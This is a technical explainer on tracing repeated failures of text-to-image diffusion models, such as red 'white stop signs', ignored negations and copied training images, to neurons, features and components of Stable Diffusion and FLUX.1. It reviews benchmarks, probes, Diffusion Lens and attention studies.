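# Finding the neurons behind failures in text-to-image models

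## How text-to-image models work and where their neurons are

A text-to-image model is a system of neural networks that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Stable Diffusion (2022) and FLUX.1 (2024), two widely studied examples, are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. These models repeat certain mistakes. For example, FLUX.1 tends to paint the sign red when given the prompt "a white stop sign", and starting again from different noise does not reliably fix the color. Researchers have begun to look for the causes of such mistakes in the activity of single neurons or in patterns of activity across many neurons, and to correct the pictures by changing that activity.

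### From prompt to picture

To turn the prompt "a white stop sign" into an image, software first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A network called the text encoder then turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Tokens influence one another inside the encoder, so the vector for "sign" can contain information about "white" and "stop". The early versions of Stable Diffusion use the text encoder from CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions. Greenberg (2025), in *Demystifying Flux Architecture*, describes this encoder as frozen, meaning that its weights stayed fixed while the rest of Stable Diffusion learned to use its output. If the encoder's vectors lose part of the prompt's meaning, the later stages of the model can't recover it from the prompt.

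A second network, the image generator, turns noise into an image, guided by those vectors. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021), the paper behind Stable Diffusion, placed the generator between the two halves of an autoencoder. The first half compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and the second half expands the latent into an image again. The generator works on the latent instead of pixels, so it handles far fewer numbers. A colour image of 512 × 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers. The autoencoder in FLUX.1 shrinks each side by a factor of eight and keeps 16 numbers at each remaining position, which leaves 65,536.

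Generation starts from a latent full of random numbers. A single number, the seed, determines them, so the same prompt and seed give the same image. A researcher can therefore run a prompt twice from one seed, once with a neuron active and once without, and attribute any difference between the images to that neuron. Much of the later evidence relies on this method.

The image generator then estimates the noise in the latent, removes a little of it, and repeats. Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, a study of copied training images, write one such step as

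$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y), \qquad x_{t-1} = \frac{x_t - s_t\,\hat{\epsilon}}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}, \qquad s_t = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}}$$

- $x_t$ is the noisy latent at step $t$. The steps count down from $T$, where the latent is pure noise, to 0, where it is finished.
- $y$ stands for the text encoder's vectors.
- $\epsilon_\theta$ is the image generator, with $\theta$ for its weights. Its output, $\hat{\epsilon}$, is an estimate of the noise in $x_t$.
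- $\alpha_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 from a fixed schedule. The smaller it is, the more noise belongs to step $t$.
- $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is the product of all the $\alpha$ values from step 1 to step $t$. It measures how much of a clean image would survive $t$ steps of added noise.
- $s_t$ sets how much of the estimated noise this step takes away.

The fractions in the formula come from how the network is trained. Developers take the latent $x_0$ of a real image, draw random noise $\epsilon$, and mix the two as $x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon$. They give the network this mixture, the step number and the caption, and adjust $\theta$ to reduce the squared error $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y)\|^2$. The network therefore estimates all the noise in the latent at once. The factor $s_t$ scales that estimate down to the amount one step should remove,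 and dividing by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ scales the remainder back up. The standard sampler also adds a little fresh random noise after every step except the last, which the formula above omits.

Stable Diffusion usually runs the image generator twice per step, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and exaggerates the difference between the two estimates. The guidance scale sets how much it exaggerates this difference. After the final step, the second half of the autoencoder expands the latent into the finished picture of a stop sign.

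### How attention carries words into the image

The step formula hides the most important part for tracing failures, which is how $y$ gets into $\epsilon_\theta$. In Stable Diffusion it enters through cross-attention, an operation that lets each position in the image draw on each token of the prompt:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V, \qquad Q = HW_Q,\quad K = YW_K,\quad V = YW_V$$

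$H$ is a table whose rows each describe one position in the half-finished image, and $Y$ is a table whose rows are the text encoder's vectors, one per token. $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are tables of weights learned in training. Multiplying $H$ by $W_Q$ gives each image position a query (a row of $Q$), and multiplying $Y$ by $W_K$ and $W_V$ gives each token a key (a row of $K$) and a value (a row of $V$).

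The product $QK^T$ compares each query with each key, giving one score for each pair of position and token. The superscript $T$ means that the rows and columns of $K$ are swapped. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in a query or key, keeps the scores from growing with the size of the vectors. Softmax then turns each position's scores into positive weights that add up to one. Each position receives the average of the tokens' values under these weights, so the queries and keys determine how much each token contributes.

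Suppose a position in the middle of the sign gives weight 0.5 to "sign", 0.3 to "stop" and 0.2 to "white". It receives half of the value vector for "sign" and smaller shares of the other two. The position may come out red instead of white because the weight on "white" is too small, or because the value vectors for "stop" and "sign" themselves encode red.

In Stable Diffusion, keys and values come from the prompt alone, while queries come from the image and so change with the seed and the step. For a given prompt, each value vector is therefore the same on every seed and at every step, and a researcher can read it without generating an image.

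### Two designs: Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX.1

Most of the neuron-level evidence on copied images comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose image generator is a U-Net. A U-Net passes the latent through down-blocks that shrink its grid, a middle block at the coarsest scale, and up-blocks that enlarge the grid again. Most of its layers are convolutions, which compute each position from its neighbours. The U-Net has about 860 million parameters and the text encoder has 123 million (*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, 2026).

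According to *Generative Models* (2026), another textbook, the U-Net adds the step number to the activity inside its convolutional blocks and receives the text through cross-attention layers that follow those blocks at each scale. Hintersdorf and colleagues searched the cross-attention layers because these are the only components of the U-Net that process the text vectors directly. The wording of the prompt can therefore affect the picture only through these layers.

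FLUX.1, which Black Forest Labs released in August 2024, is a diffusion transformer, a newer kind of model that treats both the image and the text as sequences of tokens. *SHIFT* (2026), a study of steering in FLUX.1, contrasts diffusion transformers with early models, which were mostly based on U-Nets. Black Forest Labs has not published a technical description of FLUX.1, so Greenberg reconstructed the design from its source code. The model has 12 billion parameters and two text encoders. Google's language model T5 supplies a vector for each token in the prompt, while CLIP supplies a single vector for the whole prompt.

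At 512 × 512 pixels, FLUX.1 divides the 64 × 64 latent into a 32 × 32 grid of patches, giving 1,024 image tokens alongside 512 positions for text tokens. The tokens first pass through 19 double-stream blocks, where image and text have separate weights and interact only through joint attention. The attention formula stays the same, but the queries, keys and values from both streams are joined end to end, so each token can draw on both text and image. The tokens then pass through 38 single-stream blocks, where image and text share one set of weights.

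Each block in FLUX.1 rewrites the text vectors, partly in response to the emerging image, whereas Stable Diffusion passes them to every layer unchanged. In FLUX.1, the activity for the word "stop" therefore differs between blocks, steps and seeds. FLUX.1 also combines CLIP's single vector for the prompt with the step number and uses the result to rescale and shift the activity in its blocks, so blocking one route for the text does not necessarily block the other.

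The two models also differ in what they predict at each step. FLUX.1 predicts a velocity, the direction from noise towards a finished latent. Here $x_0$ is pure noise and $x_1$ is the clean latent, the reverse of the numbering above. Training uses points on the straight line between them, $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\,x_1$, and teaches the network $v_\theta$ to output $x_1 - x_0$. Generation starts from noise and repeatedly moves the latent a short distance along the predicted velocity, $x_{t+\Delta t} = x_t + \Delta t \cdot v_\theta(x_t, t, y)$. The variant FLUX.1 [schnell], trained to imitate the full model in fewer steps, needs as few as one step.

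### Neurons and learned features

In this report, a neuron is one output coordinate of a layer. Its activity is the value at that coordinate, and switching the neuron off means setting that value to zero.

In a cross-attention value layer, the layer is the multiplication $V = YW_V$. Neuron $j$ is column $j$ of $V$, and it has one number for each token:

$$v_{m,j} = \sum_k Y_{m,k}\,(W_V)_{k,j}$$

For token $m$, the neuron's value is a weighted sum of the coordinates of the text vector, with learned weights. Switching the neuron off removes one coordinate from the content that every token can pass to the image, without changing that layer's attention weights. Deleting column $j$ of $W_V$ has the same effect permanently.

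A feed-forward layer, also called an MLP, works on one token or image position at a time. It takes a vector $x$, computes many intermediate numbers from it, and combines these into an output:

$$a_j = g(w_j \cdot x + b_j), \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j a_j u_j + c$$

Each $a_j$ is the activity of one neuron. The weights $w_j$ and the offset $b_j$ determine which inputs excite the neuron, and it adds the vector $u_j$ to the output when it is active. The function $g$ is fixed and nonlinear, and $c$ is a constant. In a double-stream block of FLUX.1, the text and the image have separate feed-forward layers, so each neuron there belongs to either the text stream or the image stream.

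Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things rather than to a single one, such as redness or stop signs. The usual explanation is that a network has to represent far more things than a layer has neurons. It can still keep them apart, though imperfectly, by giving each thing its own direction, which is a particular combination of activity across many neurons. A layer can hold far more slightly overlapping directions than it has neurons, and the overlaps seldom do much harm because few things occur in any one picture. As a result, any single neuron takes part in many directions.

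Value layers give another reason to doubt that single neurons are meaningful units, because no nonlinear function acts on their coordinates one by one. Within an attention head (one of several attention operations that run in parallel), one could rotate the coordinates of the values, undo the rotation in the next layer, and get exactly the same images from a different set of neurons. The architecture therefore doesn't require any single coordinate to mean anything. Yet Hintersdorf and colleagues found that neuron 25 in the first value layer of Stable Diffusion 1.4 helps the model copy several training images of people, and that neuron 221 helps it copy several podcast covers. Training can evidently tie particular content to particular coordinates, though each of these neurons is involved in copying more than one image.

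The alternative is to look for the directions themselves. A learned feature is a direction in a layer's activity that tends to respond to one thing. Researchers find such directions by training a second network to describe the activity, on each input, with only a few active features out of many:

$$\text{activity} \approx \sum_i z_i f_i + \text{constant}$$

Here $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $z_i$ is its strength, which is zero for most features on any given input. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) trained networks of this kind on the feed-forward layers of FLUX.1. One of the resulting features in the image stream is active on red regions of any object. Such a feature usually combines many neurons, so switching it off changes each of them a little without removing any entirely.

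A feature can be steered as well as switched off, by multiplying its strength $z_i$ by a chosen factor. Mazur and colleagues tried this with a group of text-stream features for "cat", on 12 prompts with three seeds each. They multiplied the features' strength by −30, which reverses their contribution. Doing this in the first two of four denoising steps removed the cat from 72.2% of the images, but doing it in the last two steps removed it from none. By then the image already contains a cat, and the word has little further effect. A test that switches off a unit too late can therefore miss that the image depended on it.

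### Failures and stored associations

A failure is a wrong output that recurs across seeds for a given kind of prompt. If the prompt asks for a stop sign in another color, one red sign may be due to the starting noise, but red signs on most seeds are a failure. A stored association is a link learned in training that makes one concept evoke another. It is a hypothesis about what causes the failure we see in the images. Four cases show how the two relate.

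- **A copied image.** Some captions from the training data make Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduce the matching training image almost exactly, whatever the seed. The association links a caption to one particular picture.
- **A wrong colour.** The words "stop sign" call up red strongly enough to override "white". The same link gives the right answer whenever the prompt mentions no colour.
- **An ignored "without".** A prompt asks for a sofa without a cat, and the picture contains a cat. The word "cat" calls up the animal as it should, and the word that ought to cancel it has too little effect.
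- **A default gender.** A prompt asks for a doctor and leaves the person's gender open, but nearly every seed produces a man. No single picture contradicts the prompt, so the failure exists only in the proportions over many pictures.

A method that removes associations will not suit all four cases equally well. Only the copied image looks like stored content worth removing. The link between stop signs and red is useful, but it is too strong relative to the rest of the prompt. The model may ignore "without" only because it represents negation weakly, with no faulty association involved.

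For each failure, we want to know which neurons or features it depends on and whether they store the association behind it. Experiments can test dependence fairly directly. If the failure stops when a few neurons are turned off, but continues when the same number of randomly chosen neurons are turned off, it depends on those few. Storage is a stronger claim, because a neuron may only pass on a signal that triggers a process elsewhere. Silencing that neuron would stop the failure without removing the stored material. Hintersdorf and colleagues describe their neurons both as storing training images and as triggering their reproduction. They call them "responsible for memorizing particular training samples", but also explain that they trigger copying that other parts of the U-Net, such as its convolutional layers, carry out.

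### Which models researchers can open up

All of this work requires access to the model's weights, because it involves reading and changing activity inside the model. Outsiders can therefore do it only with open-weight models, which anyone can download. In September 2026, closed models held the top 17 places in Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, which ranks models by people's preferences between images. OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst was first, and the highest-ranked open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1, was 18th. By 12 November, a newer model, MiniMax's H3-Image, led the open-weight ranking, according to 爱范儿's *MiniMax H3-Image 发布后，登顶AA文生图、图像编辑开放权重双榜* (2026).

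The models that researchers have examined most closely rank much lower. FLUX.1 [dev] was 129th on the September list and FLUX.1 [schnell] was 140th. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a close relative of version 1.4, was last of 165. Because these models are old, the findings are limited evidence of how often current products fail, and a newer model may well paint the stop sign white. Their age matters less for understanding how a network of this type can hold an association, as long as the newer model is of the same type.

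Some text-to-image models don't use diffusion. 凤凰网's *英伟达开放Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B权重，完整框架部分评测超GPT Image 2* (2026) describes one, Nvidia's Nemotron-Labs-Image, which generates a sequence of image tokens, each conditioned on the ones before it, and uses a decoder to turn the sequence into a picture. The article reports that Nvidia released the model's weights in November 2026 for non-commercial research and evaluation. Researchers could switch off neurons in this model too, but they would need new counterparts to measurements that rely on the first noise estimate and to interventions timed to the early denoising steps.

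## Measuring the failure and finding which part of the system fails

### Turning a failure into a test

The complaint "FLUX.1 can't paint a white stop sign" is too vague to trace to neurons. A researcher who switches off a neuron needs to know which images count as failures and how often failures occur before and after. A testable version of the complaint specifies a prompt ("a white stop sign on a street corner"), a wrong outcome (most of the sign's face is red) and the number of seeds.

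The number of seeds limits how small an effect the test can detect. If 16 of 20 images show a red sign, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 58% to 92%, and a fall to 65% after switching off a neuron could easily be chance. If 160 of 200 images do, the interval narrows to between 74% and 85%. A claim about white stop signs in general also needs prompts for many different scenes, because 200 images of one street corner give a precise rate only for that prompt.

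The test also needs a baseline, the rate at which the same outcome occurs without its supposed cause. For the stop sign, the baseline can come from running a matched prompt, such as "a white road sign on a street corner", on the same seeds. If those signs come out red too, the word "stop" is not the cause. A closer match between the two prompts leaves fewer explanations for a difference between the images.

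Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, built a very large test from such pairs. They matched each negated prompt, such as "a desk without a lamp", with a positive one, and generated both images from the same seed where the model allowed it. Image-recognition models scored how clearly the negated concept, here the lamp, appeared in each image, from 0 to 1. The positive image's score minus the negated image's score measures how much the negation changed the picture. This difference averaged at most 0.038 for three open models, and about 0.09 for GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image.

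A difference near zero can mean that the model draws the lamp both times or that it never draws it, so Gautam and colleagues also labelled each pair by its two scores. Depending on the model, the unwanted thing appeared clearly in both images in 8% to 19% of pairs, and the model only partly suppressed it in another 9% to 25%. Almost no pair showed it only under the negated prompt. In most of the remaining pairs, even the positive image scored too low for a label, so the average differences are small partly because the models drew some things only weakly or the detectors recognised them only weakly.

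The people who label the images should not know which condition produced each one, because someone hoping for an improvement may count doubtful cases as improvements. Gautam and colleagues checked their automatic scores with a blinded study in which nine annotators labelled 420 pairs. Studies of copied training images can use a similarity score in place of most human judgement.

### Choosing a failure from a list

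Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) show in *FineGRAIN* how widely failure rates vary within one model. They wrote 25 to 30 prompts for each of 27 types of failure, including wrong colours, wrong counts, distorted anatomy, garbled text and ignored negation. Five open models generated the images, and people gave each image a yes-or-no label.

FLUX satisfied 51% of the prompts on average, but results varied widely by type of prompt. It put the right colour on the right object for 93% of the colour prompts, followed negations in 25% of cases, and satisfied none of the prompts requiring several counts at once or long text. Both extremes make failures harder to trace, because a 7% failure rate leaves few bad images to study and a 100% failure rate leaves no good images for comparison. When every image fails, an easier version of the task can supply good ones. In a separate counting test, FLUX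 drew the right number for 66% of prompts with one object, 10% with two and 3% with three.

Hayes and colleagues also tested an automatic judge. A vision model answers a question about the image, such as "How many dogs are in this image?", and a language model compares the answer with the prompt. The question omits the expected number because vision models that saw the prompt were more likely to confirm it. On prompts that some models satisfied and others did not, this judge agreed with people 67.4% of the time, compared with 57.7% for VQAScore, an established automatic score. Random guessing would agree 50% of the time where good and bad images are equally common, so neither judge could replace human labels in a test that looks for small effects.

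### Finding failures without a list

A list of failures covers only those somebody has already noticed. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) instead compared generated images with real ones and looked for anything that was rarer or more common in the generated images. They took 10,000 captioned images from LAION-5B, a large collection of web images used to train many generators, and had four models each generate an image from every caption.

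To compare the two sets, they passed every image through DINOv2, an image-recognition network, and described its activity with 32,000 learned features, which they found with a type of network called a sparse autoencoder. These features belong to DINOv2 and describe the finished pictures, so they reveal nothing directly about the inside of the generator. The score for feature $k$ is

$$\delta(k) = \sigma\big(\mathbb{E}_{x'}[\xi_k(x')] - \mathbb{E}_{x}[\xi_k(x)]\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

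- $\xi_k(x)$ is the activity of feature $k$ on image $x$.
- $\mathbb{E}_{x'}$ is the average over generated images, and $\mathbb{E}_{x}$ the average over real ones.
- $\sigma$ squeezes the difference into the range from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for no difference.

Bohacek and colleagues call a feature suppressed if its score is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9. These cut-offs correspond to a difference of about 2.2 units of activity in either direction. The cut-offs are a convention, because the size of a unit depends on how the autoencoder scales its features.

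All four models (Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky) underproduced features more often than they overproduced them. Bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents appeared too rarely, while wood textures, palm trees and dark shadows under animals appeared too often. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 shared most of their blind spots, with a correlation of 0.82 between their scores. Version 1.5 correlated less with PixArt (0.41) and Kandinsky (0.46), which suggests that many blind spots come from a particular model's design or training and not from the web images alone. Features that are rare in real images tended to show the largest discrepancies.

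The method produces candidate failures that need testing. Some discrepancies arise because a caption omits much of what its photograph shows, which isn't a failure of the generator. A researcher who wants to trace the missing bird feeders still has to write prompts that mention a bird feeder and count how often one appears in the generated images.

### Things a prompt mentions but does not ask for

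Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway*, ran such a test on a broader failure that includes ignoring the word "without". They studied prompts that mention something, called the target, without asking for it. They named the failure over-realization, which means that the target appears in a way the prompt does not call for. They used a theory from linguistics to identify four situations in which this can happen, and collected 698 prompts.

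- Negation (200 prompts): a bathroom with "no horse anywhere in the scene".
- Thoughts (75 prompts): a woman at a train station imagines her dead friend arriving.
- Comparisons (237 prompts): "The coach is as fierce as a tiger."
- Viewpoint (186 prompts): a man holds a whiteboard against his chest, with "Good luck!" written on the hidden side.

The target may sometimes appear legitimately, for example when the dead friend is inside a thought bubble. Huang and colleagues therefore counted an image as a failure only if the target disrupted the scene, as when the coach has a tiger's head, or appeared as an uncalled-for detail, such as a tiger on the team's banner. They called the first kind of failure disruptive and the second silent, and counted images without the target as correct.

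All eight systems failed often, on 41% to 73% of images.

| System | Access | Negation | Thoughts | Comparisons | Viewpoint | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1.5 | closed | 2% | 61% | 51% | 69% | 43% |
| Nano Banana | closed | 12% | 56% | 41% | 95% | 49% |
| Ideogram v3 | closed | 8% | 53% | 32% | 83% | 41% |
| FLUX.1-dev | open | 43% | 73% | 39% | 75% | 53% |
| Qwen-Image | open | 64% | 89% | 62% | 89% | 73% |
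| OmniGen2 | open | 51% | 86% | 45% | 81% | 61% |
| SD3.5-Medium | open | 34% | 87% | 40% | 78% | 54% |
| SD3.5-Large | open | 64% | 84% | 61% | 76% | 68% |

The closed systems failed on at most 12% of the negation prompts, against 34% to 64% for the open ones, but they had no such advantage on viewpoint prompts. Most viewpoint failures were disruptive, because the model turned the hidden writing towards the camera. Only 7% to 28% of comparison failures were disruptive. In the rest, the target appeared without disrupting the image, such as a tiger on a banner, and readers who find that acceptable can discount those cases.

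These rates are for deliberately hard prompts. Annotators kept a prompt only if at least one of three images from Google's Gemini failed, except for the negation prompts, which came from templates. Huang and colleagues therefore also tested 397 prompts from real users, selected by wording alone. Across all systems, 60% of images failed for negation, 51% for thoughts, 28% for comparisons and 80% for viewpoint. Closed systems did much worse on these negations than on the templated ones, failing on 28% to 55% of images. Users mostly negated a part or attribute of the subject ("faceless", "without laces"), whereas the templates excluded a separate object. So the low negation rates in the table show success with only one simple form of negation. The four situations together made up only about 2% of a random sample of user prompts.

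The failure rate would be misleading if the targets would appear in these scenes anyway. For example, a coach might stand in front of a tiger banner because many teams have tiger mascots. To check this, Huang and colleagues replaced the target word with a blank, as in "The coach is as fierce as a \_\_\_\_", generated new images with the same settings and counted how often a tiger still appeared. When averaged over the prompts for each situation, the target appeared in at most 9% of any system's images and in less than 5% of any open model's, so the word itself causes most of the unwanted targets.

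A language model, Claude Opus 5, labelled most of the images by answering a series of yes-or-no questions. Its labels for whether an image failed agreed with human labels at a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two human annotators agreed with each other at 0.75. The model did worse on viewpoint prompts, at 0.60 compared with 0.79 for the humans. It also labelled slightly too many images as failures. When one of the researchers relabelled 202 of the images from user prompts without seeing the model's answers, the corrected failure rate for viewpoint prompts fell from 80% to 68%.

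### Why common scores favour the wrong image

Developers often use automatic scores instead of a purpose-built test to measure how well an image matches its prompt. CLIPScore compares CLIP's vector for the image with its vector for the prompt. VQAScore is the probability that a question-answering model assigns to "yes" when the question is whether the image shows what the prompt describes. PickScore and HPSv2 predict which image people would prefer.

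Huang and colleagues compared these scores on pairs of images from the same prompt and model, where one seed had failed and the other had not. CLIPScore, PickScore and HPSv2 gave the failed image the higher score in 64% to 66% of pairs. With VQAScore, the correct image scored higher in 95% of pairs for negation, but the failed image scored higher in 67% of pairs for thoughts and 75% for comparisons. A language model used as a judge chose the correct image in 88% of all pairs.

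The likely reason is that such scores count everything a prompt mentions as something the image should contain. A picture of a coach with a tiger shows both things named, so it matches the words better than a picture of a fierce coach alone. CLIP and the image generators both learn from captions that mostly name what is visible, which encourages this reading. *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (Vatsa, Bharati and Singh, 2026), a survey of such failures, reports that explicit negation occurs in only about 0.4% to 2.5% of captions in several widely used datasets.

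A search for the neurons behind a failure can pick the wrong ones if it relies on a poor metric. Suppose a researcher switches off neurons one at a time and selects those whose removal raises CLIPScore. For the fierce coach, this procedure could select neurons that keep the tiger out of the image.

### Whether the rewriter causes the failure

Once the failure rate has been measured reliably, the next task is to find the stage where the prompt's meaning gets lost. Closed systems add a language model before the text encoder, which rewrites the user's prompt and adds detail. Their good results on negation might come from this rewriter rather than from a better image generator.

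Huang and colleagues tested this by giving rewritten prompts to the five open models. Ideogram's rewriter cut their failure rates on templated negations to 11% or less, close to the closed systems' level, mostly by deleting the target word. Across all situations, the models failed on 2% of images when the rewriter had dropped the target, but on 38% when the new prompt explicitly excluded it and on 60% when the prompt merely mentioned it. Qwen's rewriter usually kept the word and added a statement that the thing was absent. This raised Qwen-Image's failure rate on negation prompts from 64% to 81%.

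The open models can therefore produce the right picture if the word "horse" never reaches them, but they do not reliably follow an instruction to leave the horse out. Huang and colleagues added the sentence "No tiger should appear in the image", with the noun changed to match each prompt, to prompts about thoughts and comparisons. The target then became rare in GPT-Image's pictures. In the open models' pictures, it was as common as before for thoughts and more common for comparisons, where its share rose from 54% to 66%. The open models received these prompts unaltered, so the fault must lie in their text encoder or image generator.

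### Looking inside the text encoder with Diffusion Lens

Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, found a way to see what a text encoder has worked out partway through. Normally the image generator receives the vectors from the encoder's last layer. Diffusion Lens takes them from an earlier layer and generates an image from those instead:

$$I_l = \mathrm{Diff}\big(\mathrm{ln}_f(h^l)\big)$$

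Here $h^l$ holds the vectors for all tokens after layer $l$, and $\mathrm{ln}_f$ is the encoder's final normalization, which rescales them into a form the generator can use. $\mathrm{Diff}$ is the full image generation process. The method needs no additional training.

Toker and colleagues applied it to every fourth layer of the encoders in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and DeepFloyd, with four seeds per prompt. In DeepFloyd, which uses the T5 encoder, images for simple prompts were complete at earlier layers than images for complex ones. "A cow" was complete by layer 8, "a yellow dolphin" by layer 16, and "a pink snail and an orange donut" only at the last layer, 24. For complex prompts, images from earlier layers often contained the right objects and colours in the wrong combinations.

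Toker and colleagues use the same images to sort failures into two kinds. In a "complete failure", no layer gives a correct image. In "success then failure", an earlier layer gives one but the last layer does not. For simple prompts with one coloured object or a relation such as "a cat in a box", about 80% of failures were of the second kind. In these cases, the encoder's later layers seem to have degraded a usable representation of the prompt.

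That figure probably overstates how often this happens. Each prompt has several chances to succeed at the earlier layers, and some of those images may be right by luck, just as an image generated with another seed at the last layer might have been. A fair comparison would generate the same number of extra images at the last layer, using new seeds.

Prompts with two coloured objects failed most often. For "a green cat and a blue rocket", intermediate layers produced a green cat and a blue rocket separately, but the final image did not combine them. For "a black bird and a green bear", however, the bear was black at every layer. Toker and colleagues suggest that the phrase "black bear" is so common in the training data that the bear becomes black even when "black" describes another object. Among prompts that consistently failed, at least one object never had the right colour at any earlier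 layer in 40% of cases for DeepFloyd and 70% for Stable Diffusion.

The green bear failure resembles the white stop sign failure, and Diffusion Lens cannot show where either arises because all its images pass through the same generator. If the generator associates bears with black, the bear will come out black whichever layer supplies the vectors. A correct image from an early layer is stronger evidence than an incorrect one, because it shows that the layer held the needed information in a form the generator could use.

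*Intermediate Text Representation Guided Text-to-Image Generation for Enhancing One-and-Only Alignment* (2026) points out that, in information-theoretic terms, a later layer can never hold more information about the prompt than an earlier one, because each layer computes its output from the layer before. The unprocessed words therefore hold at least as much information as any layer. The encoder can only put that information into a more convenient form, so it is more useful to ask whether the generator makes use of that form.

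### What probes of the text encoder show

A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activity to test whether that activity encodes a particular distinction. To study over-realization, Huang and colleagues paired each prompt that mentions a target that should not appear in the image with a rewritten version in which it should. For example, they rewrote "The coach is as fierce as a tiger" as "The coach is standing next to a tiger". The probe received only the text encoder's vector for "tiger" and classified which of the two prompts the vector came from. A linear probe does this by computing a learned weighted sum of the vector's coordinates and checking whether it exceeds a threshold. To rule out the possibility that the probe had only memorized particular nouns, Huang and colleagues tested it on target words that were not in its training data.

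They probed four encoders: two versions of CLIP, T5 and Qwen2.5-VL. The probes were right 95% to 100% of the time on negation prompts, 81% to 92% on thoughts, and 87% to 94% on comparisons. On viewpoint prompts they were right only 53% to 62% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and no layer of any encoder did much better.

Qwen-Image's text encoder, Qwen2.5-VL, can also answer questions, so Huang and colleagues asked it whether the target would be visible in an image of the prompt. For the original prompts, where the right answer is no, it answered correctly for all negations, 75% of thoughts and 84% of comparisons. Yet Qwen-Image over-realized the target in 64%, 89% and 62% of its images for those situations, respectively. For viewpoint prompts, Qwen2.5-VL's answers were right only 56% of the time.

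In three of the four situations, the encoder's output usually differs according to whether the target should be in the scene, but the generator still draws the target when it should be absent. Prompts that the probe separated more clearly did not consistently have lower failure rates.

The probe's success shows that a simple calculation can recover the distinction from the vector for "tiger". The calculation might work by detecting a trace of the neighbouring words "as fierce as", without the encoder representing anything like "this tiger is not in the scene". The result also does not show that the generator performs a similar calculation. *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (2026), a study of what text tokens absorb from a reference image, likewise cautions that finding content in a token does not establish that the model uses it.

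A probe's failure is also inconclusive. *Prompt Reinjection* (2026) reports that probes recover less and less of the prompt in deeper layers of image generators, but treats this as evidence that the information is harder to recover, not that it is gone. On viewpoint prompts, Qwen2.5-VL answered 70% of questions correctly with the rewritten prompts included. Some of the information may therefore be outside the target word's vector, or become available only when the network processes the question.

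*Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) suggests why generators might ignore the context that the encoder adds to a word's vector. The study replaced each word's vector with an average of its vectors from unrelated sentences in which the word stood at the same position. These averages keep the word's meaning and position but contain nothing about the rest of the prompt. Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 [schnell] and FLUX.2 Klein still produced images about as good as with the normal vectors, and could distinguish "a white box on a black box" from the reverse. These generators evidently derive much of the sentence structure themselves. If they do the same with "no horse", a trace of "no" in the vector for "horse" may have little effect. This is an inference, because the study used general prompts about colours, counts and positions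 and did not test negation separately.

### What attention in the image generator shows

Huang and colleagues also measured how strongly the image positions in FLUX.1-dev, SD3.5-Large and Qwen-Image attend to each word. In the "as fierce as" prompt, "tiger" received 83% to 90% as much attention as in the prompt that requests a tiger. It might have received much less if the generators were using the phrase "as fierce as". On viewpoint prompts the figure was 97% to 99%. The cue words that should suppress the target, such as "no", "imagines" and "like", received only 60% to 76% as much attention as ordinary words.

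The failure rate also varied with attention. In FLUX.1-dev, it was 44% among images with the least attention on the target and 77% among those with the most. It fell from 60% to 25% as attention on the cue words increased. The other two models showed the same trends, but the trend for the cue words was weaker.

These measurements fit the idea that generators treat a mentioned thing almost like a requested one, but they do not establish the cause. The positions that depict a tiger may attend to the word "tiger" because a tiger has already begun to form there. Attention weights also leave out the value vectors, so two prompts with equal weights could still send different content to the image. To tell cause from effect, a researcher has to change the attention or the values and see whether the target disappears.

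### Where CLIP does lose part of the prompt

Hong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *TIE*, made changes of this kind to CLIP text encoders, and their results suggest that the encoder is responsible for more of the failure. They studied prompts with several coloured objects, such as "a brown boat and a blue cat". In what they call concept loss, the cat or its colour is missing from the image. In concept confusion, the model gives a colour to the wrong object or blends the objects.

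Things mentioned later in the prompt suffered more. To find a cause, Hong and colleagues measured how evenly each word's vector spreads over its $d$ coordinates, which are the output neurons of the text encoder:

$$p_j = \frac{|c_j|}{\sum_{k=1}^{d}|c_k|}, \qquad H = -\frac{1}{\log d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} p_j \log p_j$$

Here $c_j$ is the value of coordinate $j$, and $p_j$ is its share of the vector's total activity. The token entropy $H$ is 0 if all the activity is in one coordinate and 1 if it is spread evenly across all of them. Entropy was higher for words later in the prompt, even when the same nouns appeared in both positions. It was also higher for things that the image generator lost or mixed up.

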